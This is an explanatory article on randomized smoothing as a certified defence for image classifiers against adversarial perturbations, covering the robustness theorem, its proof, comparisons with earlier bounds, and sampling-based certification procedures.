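# Randomized smoothing: certified robustness and the bias of smoothed classifiers

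## What is a smoothed classifier, and what is it for?

Randomized smoothing turns an existing model, the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. To classify an input, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the base classifier on them all and returns the most common class. The frequency of that class can be used to calculate a distance within which no change to the input alters the prediction, a guarantee that the base classifier usually lacks. Researchers developed the method in 2018 and 2019, mainly for image classifiers.

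### Perturbations and their size

Neural networks that classify photographs accurately can fail on altered photographs that look unchanged to a person. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known picture of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon once someone adds a faint pattern of noise. The altered picture is an adversarial example, and the change is an adversarial perturbation. Formally, an adversarial example for a model f at an input x is another input x′ within some small distance of x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). An attacker searches for x′ deliberately, often by following the gradient of the model's error, and so can succeed even though random noise of the same size would almost never cause the mistake.

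Researchers in this field usually use the ℓ2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The length of a perturbation δ with coordinates δ₁, …, δ_d is then √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). An image is a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, which researchers usually rescale from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. On that scale, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it would change each value by about two thirds of a level, which nobody would see. Brightening the whole image by ten levels, which a person would hardly mind, is a perturbation of length 15. A guarantee for all perturbations up to length 1 therefore covers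 many subtle attacks but very few everyday changes.

### Defences tested by attack and defences with a proof

One way to judge a defence is to attack it. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, has held up best under this kind of test, but surviving one attack doesn't show that a defence will survive others. Many defences looked sound until someone attacked them harder. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) mentions model distillation, which one group proposed as a robust defence and another group then broke. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated length changes the prediction, even if it comes from an attack that nobody has invented yet.

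Proving such a thing about a neural network directly is hard. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) note in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that finding the largest safe distance around an input is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact algorithm can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Cohen and colleagues reported that, as of 2019, exact methods had reached networks with about 100,000 activations (the outputs of internal units), and only where training had restricted what the network could express. Conservative methods enclose all the outputs that a perturbed input could produce in a larger, simpler set, and certify the input if that whole set is safe. The enclosure tends to grow looser with every layer, so these methods often fail to certify inputs that are safe. As of 2019, none of them had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet, a collection of more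 than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The definition

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a different function. Let f be the base classifier, which assigns one class to every point of a d-dimensional input space. Let ε be isotropic Gaussian noise, written N(0, σ²I): an independent draw from a normal distribution for each coordinate, always with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so that the noise favours no direction. The smoothed classifier is

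g(x) = argmax over c of P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy of x. Geometrically, the base classifier f divides the input space into regions, one for each class, and g(x) is the class whose region has the highest probability under a Gaussian centered at x. This top-class probability is p_A, and the runner-up's probability is p_B.

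*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) points out that the probability p_A is a frequency over noisy copies and is not directly related to the confidence score a network attaches to a single answer. If "cat" narrowly gets the highest score on every noisy copy, p_A is still 1. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. With σ = 0.5, the noise vector on a 224 × 224 colour image has a typical length of about 194, while the certified distances are on the order of 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the large random perturbation as drowning out the small adversarial one.

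The definition above is a majority vote in which each noisy copy contributes one label. Most networks also produce continuous scores, one per class, which are non-negative and add up to 1. A score average takes the mean of each class's score over the noisy copies and returns the class with the largest mean. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats the vote as a special case, in which the network first replaces its highest score by 1 and all others by 0. Because the vote picks a class for each copy before averaging, the two methods can return different classes. Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a score of 0.55 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0.05 on the other 40%. The vote returns "cat" with p_A = 0.6, but the average score for "cat" is 0.35, so the score average returns the other class.

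Researchers call the vote hard smoothing and the average soft smoothing. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) draws this distinction and says that no paper had yet studied soft smoothing as a certified defence. That claim seems too strong, since the certificate of Lecuyer and colleagues is based on averaged scores.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

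Turning p_A into a distance requires the standard normal distribution function Φ. Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. It grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

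A certified radius at x is a distance within which g's prediction provably does not change. For the majority vote it equals (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is 0.64 for a two-class problem with σ = 0.5 and a 90% majority. The radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier's prediction may flip at a much shorter distance. The radius also varies from input to input. It guarantees only that the prediction stays constant, so a smoothed classifier can misclassify an image and provably give the same wrong label to every image within the radius.

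Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as r grows. One ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, so its accuracy on those test images stays at 49% or better under any attack of length below 0.5. Lecuyer and colleagues also suggested using certificates for single predictions, so that a system could act on the certified ones and pass the rest to a person.

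### Where the method came from

Two groups had already used noisy voting as a heuristic defence when Lecuyer and colleagues supplied the first proof in February 2018. They borrowed it from differential privacy, a theory of how to add randomness to a database query so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and named the method PixelDP. It gave the first certified defence for ImageNet, with 60% certified accuracy at radius 0.1. Later that year Li and colleagues obtained larger radii from the same noise by bounding the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed inputs. Both bounds were looser than necessary. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues derived a tight radius by considering the worst possible base classifier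 for given p_A and p_B. Nobody can prove a larger radius from those two probabilities and σ alone. They also gave the method its present name, because their argument no longer involved privacy. *Position* (2025), a paper about certified robustness and security, still ranks the worst-case analysis as the best-performing of the three approaches.

### Why it scaled

Exact verification has to follow a perturbation through the network, whereas randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses that the certificate depends on the class probability, the noise level and the size of the perturbation, but not on the architecture, which is why the method fits any classifier without modification. A larger network makes each run slower but doesn't change the proof. Lecuyer and colleagues took advantage of this on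 ImageNet by putting a small noise-handling network in front of an existing one, Inception-v3, and fine-tuning the large network instead of training it from scratch.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from many runs, and the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty. The base classifier f must also recognise images under heavy noise, which an ordinary network does poorly. If f returns scattered labels on the noisy copies, the theorem still holds but certifies almost no robustness.

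### Two effects of averaging

A one-dimensional example shows what averaging does to a model f that returns class A for inputs between −1 and 1 and class B everywhere else. The output of f jumps from A to B at the input 1, but with noise of σ = 0.5, the probability of A on a noisy copy falls gradually, from 0.95 at the input 0 to 0.50 at 1 and 0.02 at 2. With σ = 2, that probability is only 0.38 at the input 0 and lower everywhere else, so g returns B for every input.

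The guarantee holds because the smoothed classifier's output changes slowly as the input moves, however abruptly the base classifier's output changes. Rose and Oprea (2026) explain in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that this stability comes from the averaging, not from any continuity of the base function. Averaging has this effect because the noise clouds around nearby inputs overlap. As *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts it, "a small shift cannot change a distribution much". Two clouds with σ = 0.5 whose centres lie 0.1 apart share about 92% of their probability, so moving the input by 0.1 can change the probability of any class by at most about 8 percentage points, whatever f is.

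Averaging also makes the output differ from that of the original model, as the disappearance of class A shows. Both effects of averaging grow with σ. In the plots in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), a larger σ blurs the class probabilities and shrinks the region of the weaker class until hardly any of it remains. But Cohen and colleagues proved that a two-class linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, is identical to its smoothed version. The difference arises where scores or boundaries bend. For a smooth score, it is approximately half the noise variance times the Laplacian, the sum of the score's second derivatives.

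### Three things that papers call "bias"

The smoothing bias is the difference between the smoothed output and the base output at the same input. In the one-dimensional example with σ = 0.5, the base classifier gives class A the value 1 at the input 0, and the smoothed value is 0.95. The gap of about 0.05 remains even with a million noisy copies, because the exact average itself differs from the base output.

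Sampling error is the gap between that exact average and an estimate of it from finitely many copies. An estimate of the 0.95 typically misses by about 0.02 with 100 copies and by about 0.002 with 10,000. Lecuyer and colleagues' bound on how far an attacker can move the exact average always holds, so the small failure probability of their certification procedure comes only from the estimate.

Mohapatra and colleagues use "bias" in another sense, to mean the gap in accuracy between classes, which is more clearly called class disparity. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they found that a smoothed classifier with σ = 1.0 recognised 68% of ships and 22% of cats. Smoothing bias can cause such a gap by shrinking some regions more than others, but neither quantity determines the other. Smoothing could damage all classes equally and leave no disparity, and a network can have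 a large disparity without smoothing, as on CIFAR-10, where accuracy by class ranged from 78% to 96% before any noise was added. In "locally biased" smoothing, which Anderson and colleagues describe in their survey, "biased" refers to the noise, which has a nonzero mean that depends on the input.

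## Why does a large majority under noise guarantee robustness?

If the base classifier f returns class A on 90% of the noisy copies of an input, an attacker in a two-class problem has to bring that share down to 50% before the smoothed classifier g changes its answer. The noise distributions around nearby inputs overlap, which limits how fast the share can fall as the input moves. The certified radius is the distance at which the share would reach 50% if it fell as fast as possible.

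### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues proved the result for any base classifier f, deterministic or random. Suppose that f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and returns every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_B is smaller than p_A. Then g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, which matters because in practice both are estimates. One upper bound is always available, since no other class can have a probability above 1 − p_A. Substituting it for p_B, and using Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), gives the one-against-the-rest form

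R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

which requires p_A to exceed one half. With only two classes the formulas agree.

At σ = 0.5, a two-class majority of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, 99% gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, and 99.9% gives 1.55. The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. This makes sense because Gaussian noise can reach any point of the input space, so f can return A with probability exactly 1 only if it returns A almost everywhere.

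The formula doesn't include the number of input coordinates d. The same radius guarantees less on a larger image, but larger images also tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues quantified this by applying a smoothed classifier for small images to images with twice the width and height, after averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so noise of 2σ on the large image produces the same votes as noise of σ on the small one, and the certified radius doubles. Copying each pixel of a small-image perturbation into a 2 × 2 block also doubles its ℓ2 length, so the doubled radius covers the enlarged versions of the same perturbations.

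### The base classifier that loses most votes

The proof for two classes is a worst-case argument. We write r for the length of the perturbation δ, X = x + ε for a noisy copy of the original input, and Y = x + δ + ε for a noisy copy of the perturbed one. We know only that f returns A on X with probability p_A. Many classifiers satisfy this condition, so we need the lowest probability with which any of them returns A on Y.

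Start with how much more likely a point z is under Y than under X. Let s be the position of z relative to x along the direction of δ, positive if z lies ahead of x and negative if it lies behind. Dividing one Gaussian density by the other, everything cancels except

(density of Y at z) / (density of X at z) = exp((r·s − r²/2)/σ²).

The ratio depends only on s and increases with it. It equals 1 halfway between the two centres, at s = r/2. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.3, a point one unit ahead of x is 2.8 times as likely under Y as under X, and a point one unit behind x is a quarter as likely.

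The worst-case f labels enough points A to reach probability p_A under X, choosing points with as little total probability as possible under Y. It does this by labeling points A in order of increasing ratio, starting with those farthest in the direction opposite δ, until their total probability under X reaches p_A. The resulting region for A is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and this boundary is perpendicular to δ.

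Among classifiers with the same p_A, the half-space is the worst case. Suppose another such classifier labels as A some set U ahead of the boundary and leaves out some set V behind it. U and V must have equal probability under X, because both classifiers have the same p_A. Let k be the ratio of Y's density to X's at the boundary. The ratio is at least k everywhere in U and at most k everywhere in V, so U has at least as much probability under Y as V does. The other classifier therefore keeps at least as many votes for A after the shift as the half-space does.

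What remains is to find the boundary and count. Under X, the position s is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the half-space s ≤ t has probability Φ(t/σ). This equals p_A when t = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Under Y, s has the same standard deviation but mean r, so the probability of the half-space is

Φ((t − r)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

This is the lowest possible share of votes for A at distance r. It exceeds one half exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which proves the theorem for two classes.

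With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the worst-case boundary is flat and lies 0.64 from x. A shift of 0.3 directly towards it lowers the share of A from 90% to 75%, a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, and a shift of 1 lowers it to 24%. For other classifiers with the same p_A, the share stays at 90% if the flat boundary is parallel to the shift, and rises to 97% if the shift is 0.3 directly away from the boundary. Because all these classifiers have the same p_A, a certificate that uses only p_A has to hold for the worst of them.

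The argument is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Suppose a test must decide whether a single point came from X or Y, and a false alarm means answering "Y" when the point came from X. Among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one that detects Y most often answers "Y" wherever the ratio of Y's density to X's is high. In smoothing, a vote against A corresponds to answering "Y", so a 90% majority for A fixes the false-alarm rate at 10%, and the most harmful base classifier is the best detector of the shift. For shifts shorter than 0.64, even that classifier detects fewer than half of the copies of Y.

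Rose and Oprea describe this as the standard way to derive certificates, but it requires a density ratio simple enough to rank points by. Plain Gaussian noise on an input gives such a ratio. In Rose and Oprea's setting, the random step also picks a subset of the training data, so the distribution is a mixture of an enormous number of components and the ratio is usually intractable. They instead use f-divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are, because bounds on them are easier to combine.

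### Several classes

With more than two classes, A must keep a larger share than each rival but doesn't need a majority. For any one rival, the worst arrangement has two parallel boundaries. A's region lies behind the first, as before, so its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). The rival's region lies ahead of the second, so its share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Setting the two shares equal and solving for r gives the theorem's formula, which has a factor of one half because A's share falls while the rival's rises.

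Suppose p_A = 0.6, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, with the other 30% of the votes spread over further classes. Then R = 0.25 × (0.25 + 1.28) = 0.38. At that distance, in the worst case, A and the rival each have about 30% of the votes. The one-against-the-rest form gives only 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.13, because it treats the remaining 40% as belonging to a single opponent. If p_A falls to 0.4 and p_B stays at 0.1, the one-against-the-rest form certifies nothing, while the full formula still gives 0.26.

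Despite this, Cohen and colleagues used the one-against-the-rest form in their experiments, because they had observed that the votes not going to A typically go to one runner-up. When this happens, 1 − p_A is close to the true p_B, and the simpler formula gives nearly the same radius.

### A proof that also covers scores

The same radius also follows from a bound on how steeply an average over noise can change. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, derived this bound independently. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be the mean of h(x + ε) over the noise. Then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, which means that moving x by a distance r changes Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) by at most r/σ.

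The proof by Salman and colleagues works with slopes. They set σ = 1, but the steps are the same for any σ. The slope of ĥ at x in a direction u of length 1 is

E[h(x + ε)(u·ε)]/σ²,

where E stands for the mean over the noise. The formula involves only values of h and not its slope, so h may jump. Fix the average ĥ(x) = p and ask which h makes this slope largest. The answer is again a half-space: h should be 1 where u·ε is largest and 0 elsewhere, with the boundary placed so that the average comes out at p. Moving weight from a point with a small u·ε to one with a larger u·ε always increases the slope. For the half-space the slope works out to φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density, the bell curve itself. By the chain rule, passing from ĥ to Φ⁻¹(ĥ) divides the slope by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which leaves at most 1/σ whatever p is.

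Large majorities are valuable because, by the intermediate formula, a nearly unanimous vote can shrink only slowly at first. At σ = 0.5, an average of 0.5 can change at a rate of up to 0.80 per unit of distance, an average of 0.9 at up to 0.35, and an average of 0.99 at up to 0.05. Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 1 by just enough to make this limit the same for every average.

Without the stretching, the proof would give a weaker certificate. The slope of ĥ never exceeds 1/(σ√(2π)), so an attacker must move the input at least (p_A − p_B)σ√(2π)/2 to close the gap. At σ = 0.5 this radius is 0.50 for a 90% majority and only 0.63 for a unanimous vote. It agrees with the theorem's radius when the two classes are close to a tie. Salman and colleagues note this agreement, but they give √(2/π) as the slope bound, which at σ = 1 is twice as large as necessary. That constant halves the simpler radius,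 so the two no longer agree.

Levine and colleagues instead reduced scores to votes by replacing the score h(z) at every point z with a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability h(z). The average of the tosses over the noise equals the average of the scores, and the half-space argument allows random functions, so it applies without change.

The certified radius follows from applying this result to the leading class and a rival. Within distance r, Φ⁻¹ of the leader's average falls by at most r/σ and Φ⁻¹ of the rival's rises by at most r/σ, so the rival can't overtake until 2r/σ reaches Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). If h is 1 where f returns a given class and 0 elsewhere, this is the theorem for majority votes. If h is a network's continuous score for the class, the same argument gives a radius for score averages, with the two largest average scores replacing p_A and p_B in the formula. *Are Perceptually-Aligned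 Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* states this version explicitly.

The two-class network described earlier gives "cat" a score of 0.55 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0.05 on the rest. At σ = 0.5, the majority vote returns "cat" with a certified radius of 0.13. Averaging the scores instead gives the other class 0.65 and certifies it to a radius of 0.19. Both certificates are correct because they describe different smoothed classifiers built from the same network.

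Levine and colleagues wanted the result for saliency maps, which score each pixel by its importance to a prediction. Two pixels can both be important, so their scores don't have to sum to 1 as class probabilities do, and the theorem for votes doesn't directly apply. The proof for scores doesn't require a fixed sum, but it gives a useful certificate only if the average scores are far enough apart. On ImageNet, averaging ordinary saliency maps gave vacuous certificates. Levine and colleagues obtained useful ones by setting the largest scores in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging.

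### Tightness and the linear case

Cohen and colleagues proved that the radius is tight by showing that, for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has exactly the observed p_A and p_B but makes g change its answer. One example is the classifier with parallel boundaries from the proof, with those boundaries set perpendicular to the perturbation. No region that extends beyond the ball can therefore be certified from p_A and p_B alone. Gaussian noise thus naturally gives guarantees in ℓ2 distance, and certificates that are larger or use other norms need different noise or more knowledge of f.

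For a two-class linear classifier, the radius is also the true distance to the nearest change of class. Such a classifier f returns one class where wᵀx + b is positive and the other where it is negative, so its boundary is flat. A Gaussian centred on one side of a flat boundary has more than half its probability on that side, so the majority vote agrees with f at every input off the boundary. At distance D from the boundary, p_A = Φ(D/σ), and the theorem gives R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D, which is |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖.

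For a flat decision boundary, σ cancels out of the certified radius, which equals the input's distance from the boundary. An input 0.64 from the boundary has p_A = 0.995 at σ = 0.25, 0.90 at σ = 0.5 and 0.74 at σ = 1, and its certified radius is 0.64 each time. So although σ multiplies the whole formula, more noise gives a larger radius only where p_A falls more slowly than it would near a flat boundary.

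Although the bound is tight, it can greatly understate how robust a particular smoothed classifier is. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which f returns class B on an interval around 0 and class A everywhere else. With σ = 0.5 and an interval from −0.33 to 0.33, noisy copies of the input 0 land in the interval 49% of the time. Copies of any other input land there less often, so g returns A everywhere and no perturbation can change its answer. The theorem uses only the 51% majority at 0, so it certifies a radius of just 0.013.

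Attacks give some indication of the true distance for smoothed neural networks, where it can't be computed in practice. Salman and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues by following the gradient of the averaged score. Using more noisy copies to estimate each gradient made the attack stronger and narrowed the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, with no noticeable gain beyond 128 copies. The remaining gap could come from an imperfect attack or a conservative certificate, and this kind of experiment can't separate the two.

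### How much the earlier bounds gave away

Cohen and colleagues restated the earlier guarantees of Lecuyer and colleagues and of Li and colleagues in terms of p_A and p_B. The differential-privacy argument of Lecuyer and colleagues uses an inequality that holds for every class at once:

P(f(X) = c) ≤ e^β P(f(Y) = c) + γ, with γ = 1.25 exp(−σ²β²/(2r²)).

The same inequality holds with X and Y exchanged. Applying it to the leader and the runner-up gives the radius

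R = max over β of σβ / √(2 log(1.25(1 + e^β)/(p_A − e^(2β) p_B))),

where β may not exceed 1 or ½ log(p_A/p_B). The cap at 1 comes from the standard privacy theorem for Gaussian noise and is costly. Even for a unanimous vote the radius can't exceed about 0.57σ.

Li and colleagues used the Rényi divergence, which has a parameter α > 0. Between the two noise clouds it equals αr²/(2σ²), and running both through f can only reduce it. They calculated how large the divergence must be before the leading class can change, which gives

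R = max over α of σ√(−(2/α) log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)), with M = (½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)).

This bound has no cap, but it summarizes the difference between the clouds in one number, whereas the half-space argument accounts for exactly which points gain and lose probability. These formulas give the following radii at σ = 0.5.

| p_A | p_B | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues | One against the rest |
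|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The smoothed classifier is the same in every column, and only how much robustness is proved for it differs. Li and colleagues had already made most of the improvement over the privacy bound. The tight bound adds another 12% to 24% in these examples.

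### What the certificate covers

Within the certified radius, the prediction of g stays constant, but the majority behind it can shrink. Near the edge of the radius, a 90% majority may have fallen to just over 50%, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could use such near-ties to make a system that samples the vote abstain. A larger majority can be guaranteed over a shorter distance. At σ = 0.5, a 90% majority is sure to stay above 75% within a distance of 0.30 and above 50% within 0.64.

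The base classifier f may disagree with g even at x itself. Suppose that f returns B within 0.001 of a one-dimensional input x, and A everywhere else. At σ = 0.5, only 0.16% of the noisy copies land within 0.001 of x, so g returns A at x with a certified radius of about 1.47. A system that computes a certificate and then answers with a single run of f has no guarantee.

The theorem doesn't use the true label, so a wrong prediction can have as large a radius as a right one, and wrong predictions with a nonzero radius are common. In one ImageNet test by Cohen and colleagues, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image, the procedure returned g's answer and that answer was wrong on 30% of the images. A classifier that returns "cat" for every input has an infinite certified radius everywhere, but on a test set with ten equally common classes its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius.

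## How is the guarantee computed from a finite number of noisy samples?

The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A, so we can run the base classifier f on many noisy copies of the input, count the votes for the leading class, and compute a number that p_A very probably exceeds. This bound can be too high if the leading class happens to get more votes than its true share. The user limits the probability of a wrong certificate by choosing a failure probability α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001 in most of their experiments.

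### The CERTIFY procedure

Their procedure, CERTIFY, has four steps.

1. Run f on a small first batch of n₀ noisy copies and note the most frequent class, A.
2. Run f on a fresh batch of n noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute from this count a lower bound that p_A exceeds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

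Cohen and colleagues used n₀ = 100 and n = 100,000. The second batch has to be fresh because the class that leads in the first may lead partly by luck, and reusing those votes would inflate the estimate. Choosing the wrong class from the first batch doesn't invalidate the guarantee. If A is not the smoothed classifier's true answer, its probability is at most one half, so the bound in step 3 exceeds one half with probability at most α, and otherwise the procedure abstains.

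Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. If A received k of the n votes, the bound is the value of p at which k or more votes would have probability exactly α. It uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, so it is valid for any n. Suppose σ = 0.5 and A gets 90% of the votes. The radius would be 0.64 if A's true probability were exactly 90%. With 1,000 copies, the bound is 0.867 and the radius is 0.56. With 10,000 copies they are 0.890 and 0.61, and with 100,000 copies they are 0.897 and 0.63. For a majority of this size, using more than 10,000 copies increases the radius very little.

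The guarantee applies to each input separately. With probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class that the smoothed classifier g predicts everywhere within the stated radius. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, α = 0.001 therefore allows up to ten false certificates on average, so Cohen and colleagues call their published figures approximate certified accuracy. They also derived a correction for a whole test set and found that it makes a negligible difference when α is small.

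A user who needs only the prediction can run PREDICT, which takes much less computation. It counts the votes for the two most frequent classes and returns the more frequent one if a statistical test rejects an even split between them. Otherwise it abstains. With 100 noisy copies and only two classes receiving votes, the test at α = 0.001 requires a split of at least 67 to 33. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies and reached 65% accuracy. It abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

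### A ceiling on the radius

Suppose that f returns A on every one of the n copies. The true p_A may still be slightly below 1, because a class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = α gives the Clopper–Pearson bound α^(1/n), so the radius can't exceed

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is 2.46σ with 1,000 noisy copies and 3.81σ with 100,000. This limit applies even to a classifier that returns A for every input, whose true radius is infinite.

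No statistical method can raise this ceiling while keeping its error probability at or below α. Suppose a method returned a bound higher than α^(1/n) after a unanimous vote. If the true p_A lay between α^(1/n) and that bound, a unanimous vote would have probability above α, and the method would be wrong each time one occurred.

The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of copies. A radius of σ takes 40 unanimous votes, 2σ about 300, 3σ about 5,100, 4σ about 218,000 and 5σ about 24 million. (Cohen and colleagues give a rounded figure of roughly 100,000 for 4σ.) Lowering α from 0.001 to 0.00001 reduces the ceiling only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.68σ at 100,000 copies. Ten dissenting votes among the 100,000 reduce the radius more, from 3.81σ to 3.49σ.

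In published plots, certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops to zero at the ceiling. With 100,000 copies, the drop comes at a radius of 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1. In practice, certifying a radius beyond the drop requires a larger σ.

### Bounds for score averages

The Clopper–Pearson bound needs votes that are either 0 or 1. Scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and their distribution is unknown, so a score average needs a bound that holds for every such distribution. Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest. With probability at least 1 − α, the true mean is at least

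(sample mean) − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

The subtracted term is the same whether the scores vary a lot or not at all. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance V of the scores and gives the lower bound

(sample mean) − √(2V ln(2/α)/n) − 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

When V is small, the middle term is close to zero and the last term shrinks as 1/n, much faster than the 1/√n rate of Hoeffding's bound. Liang (2025) writes the inequality with ln(1/α) in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, instead of the ln(2/α) in Maurer and Pontil's 2009 original.

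The radius is largest when every vote goes to A or every score for A equals 1. For α = 0.001, the largest possible radii are as follows.

| Noisy copies | Votes, Clopper–Pearson | Scores, Hoeffding | Scores, empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.89σ | 0.92σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.57σ | 2.10σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.08σ | 2.92σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.52σ | 3.57σ |

With Liang's version of the formula, the last entry would be 3.60σ. Votes give the largest maximum radius in every row, and with Hoeffding's inequality it takes 100,000 copies to reach about the same radius as votes do with 1,000.

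When the average is not too close to 1, scores can give a tighter bound than votes, provided that the bound takes their variance into account. Suppose that 10,000 copies give an average score of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The empirical Bernstein lower bound is then 0.894, while a 90% vote on the same number of copies gives 0.890. Votes are always 0 or 1, so they have the largest possible variance for their mean, here 0.09 against 0.01 for the scores. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance and gives only 0.881.

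### Lipschitz constant, variance and margin

The radius of a score average depends on three properties of the base model. The margin is how far the top class's average score exceeds those of the other classes. The variance of the scores determines how far the confidence bound falls below the sample mean. The Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of the score anywhere, limits the variance. A standard inequality for Gaussian noise bounds the variance by σ² times the mean squared slope of the score, which is at most σ²L².

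In 2024, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues described how these quantities interact, which they called the Lipschitz–variance–margin trade-off. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, by an overlapping group, cites their work for the finding that training on noisy images lowers the variance and tightens the confidence intervals. It also estimates the slope, as a local Lipschitz constant. For a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the estimate fell from 235 without noise in training to 19 with σ = 0.5 and 3.8 with σ = 1.0. These estimates support the finding that noise in training lowers the variance, but the limit they give on the variance is too loose to be useful. Even L = 3.8 with σ = 1.0 gives a limit of 14, while a score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

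The trade-off arises because the model's designer can choose how to convert logits, the network's raw outputs, into scores that add up to 1. The usual choice is the softmax function. With two classes, it gives the first class a score of 1/(1 + e^(−m/T)), where m is the first class's logit minus the second's and T is a setting called the temperature. A high temperature pulls all scores towards one half, which reduces both the variance and the margin. A low temperature pushes them towards 0 and 1, and as T approaches 0, each noisy copy counts as one vote for its top class.

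Suppose "cat" leads by 3 logits on 60% of the noisy copies and trails by 0.5 logits on the other 40%. The comparison of the three choices below uses 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5, with the empirical Bernstein bound for scores and the Clopper–Pearson bound for votes.

| Map from logits | Average for "cat" | Standard deviation | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
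| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Vote | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

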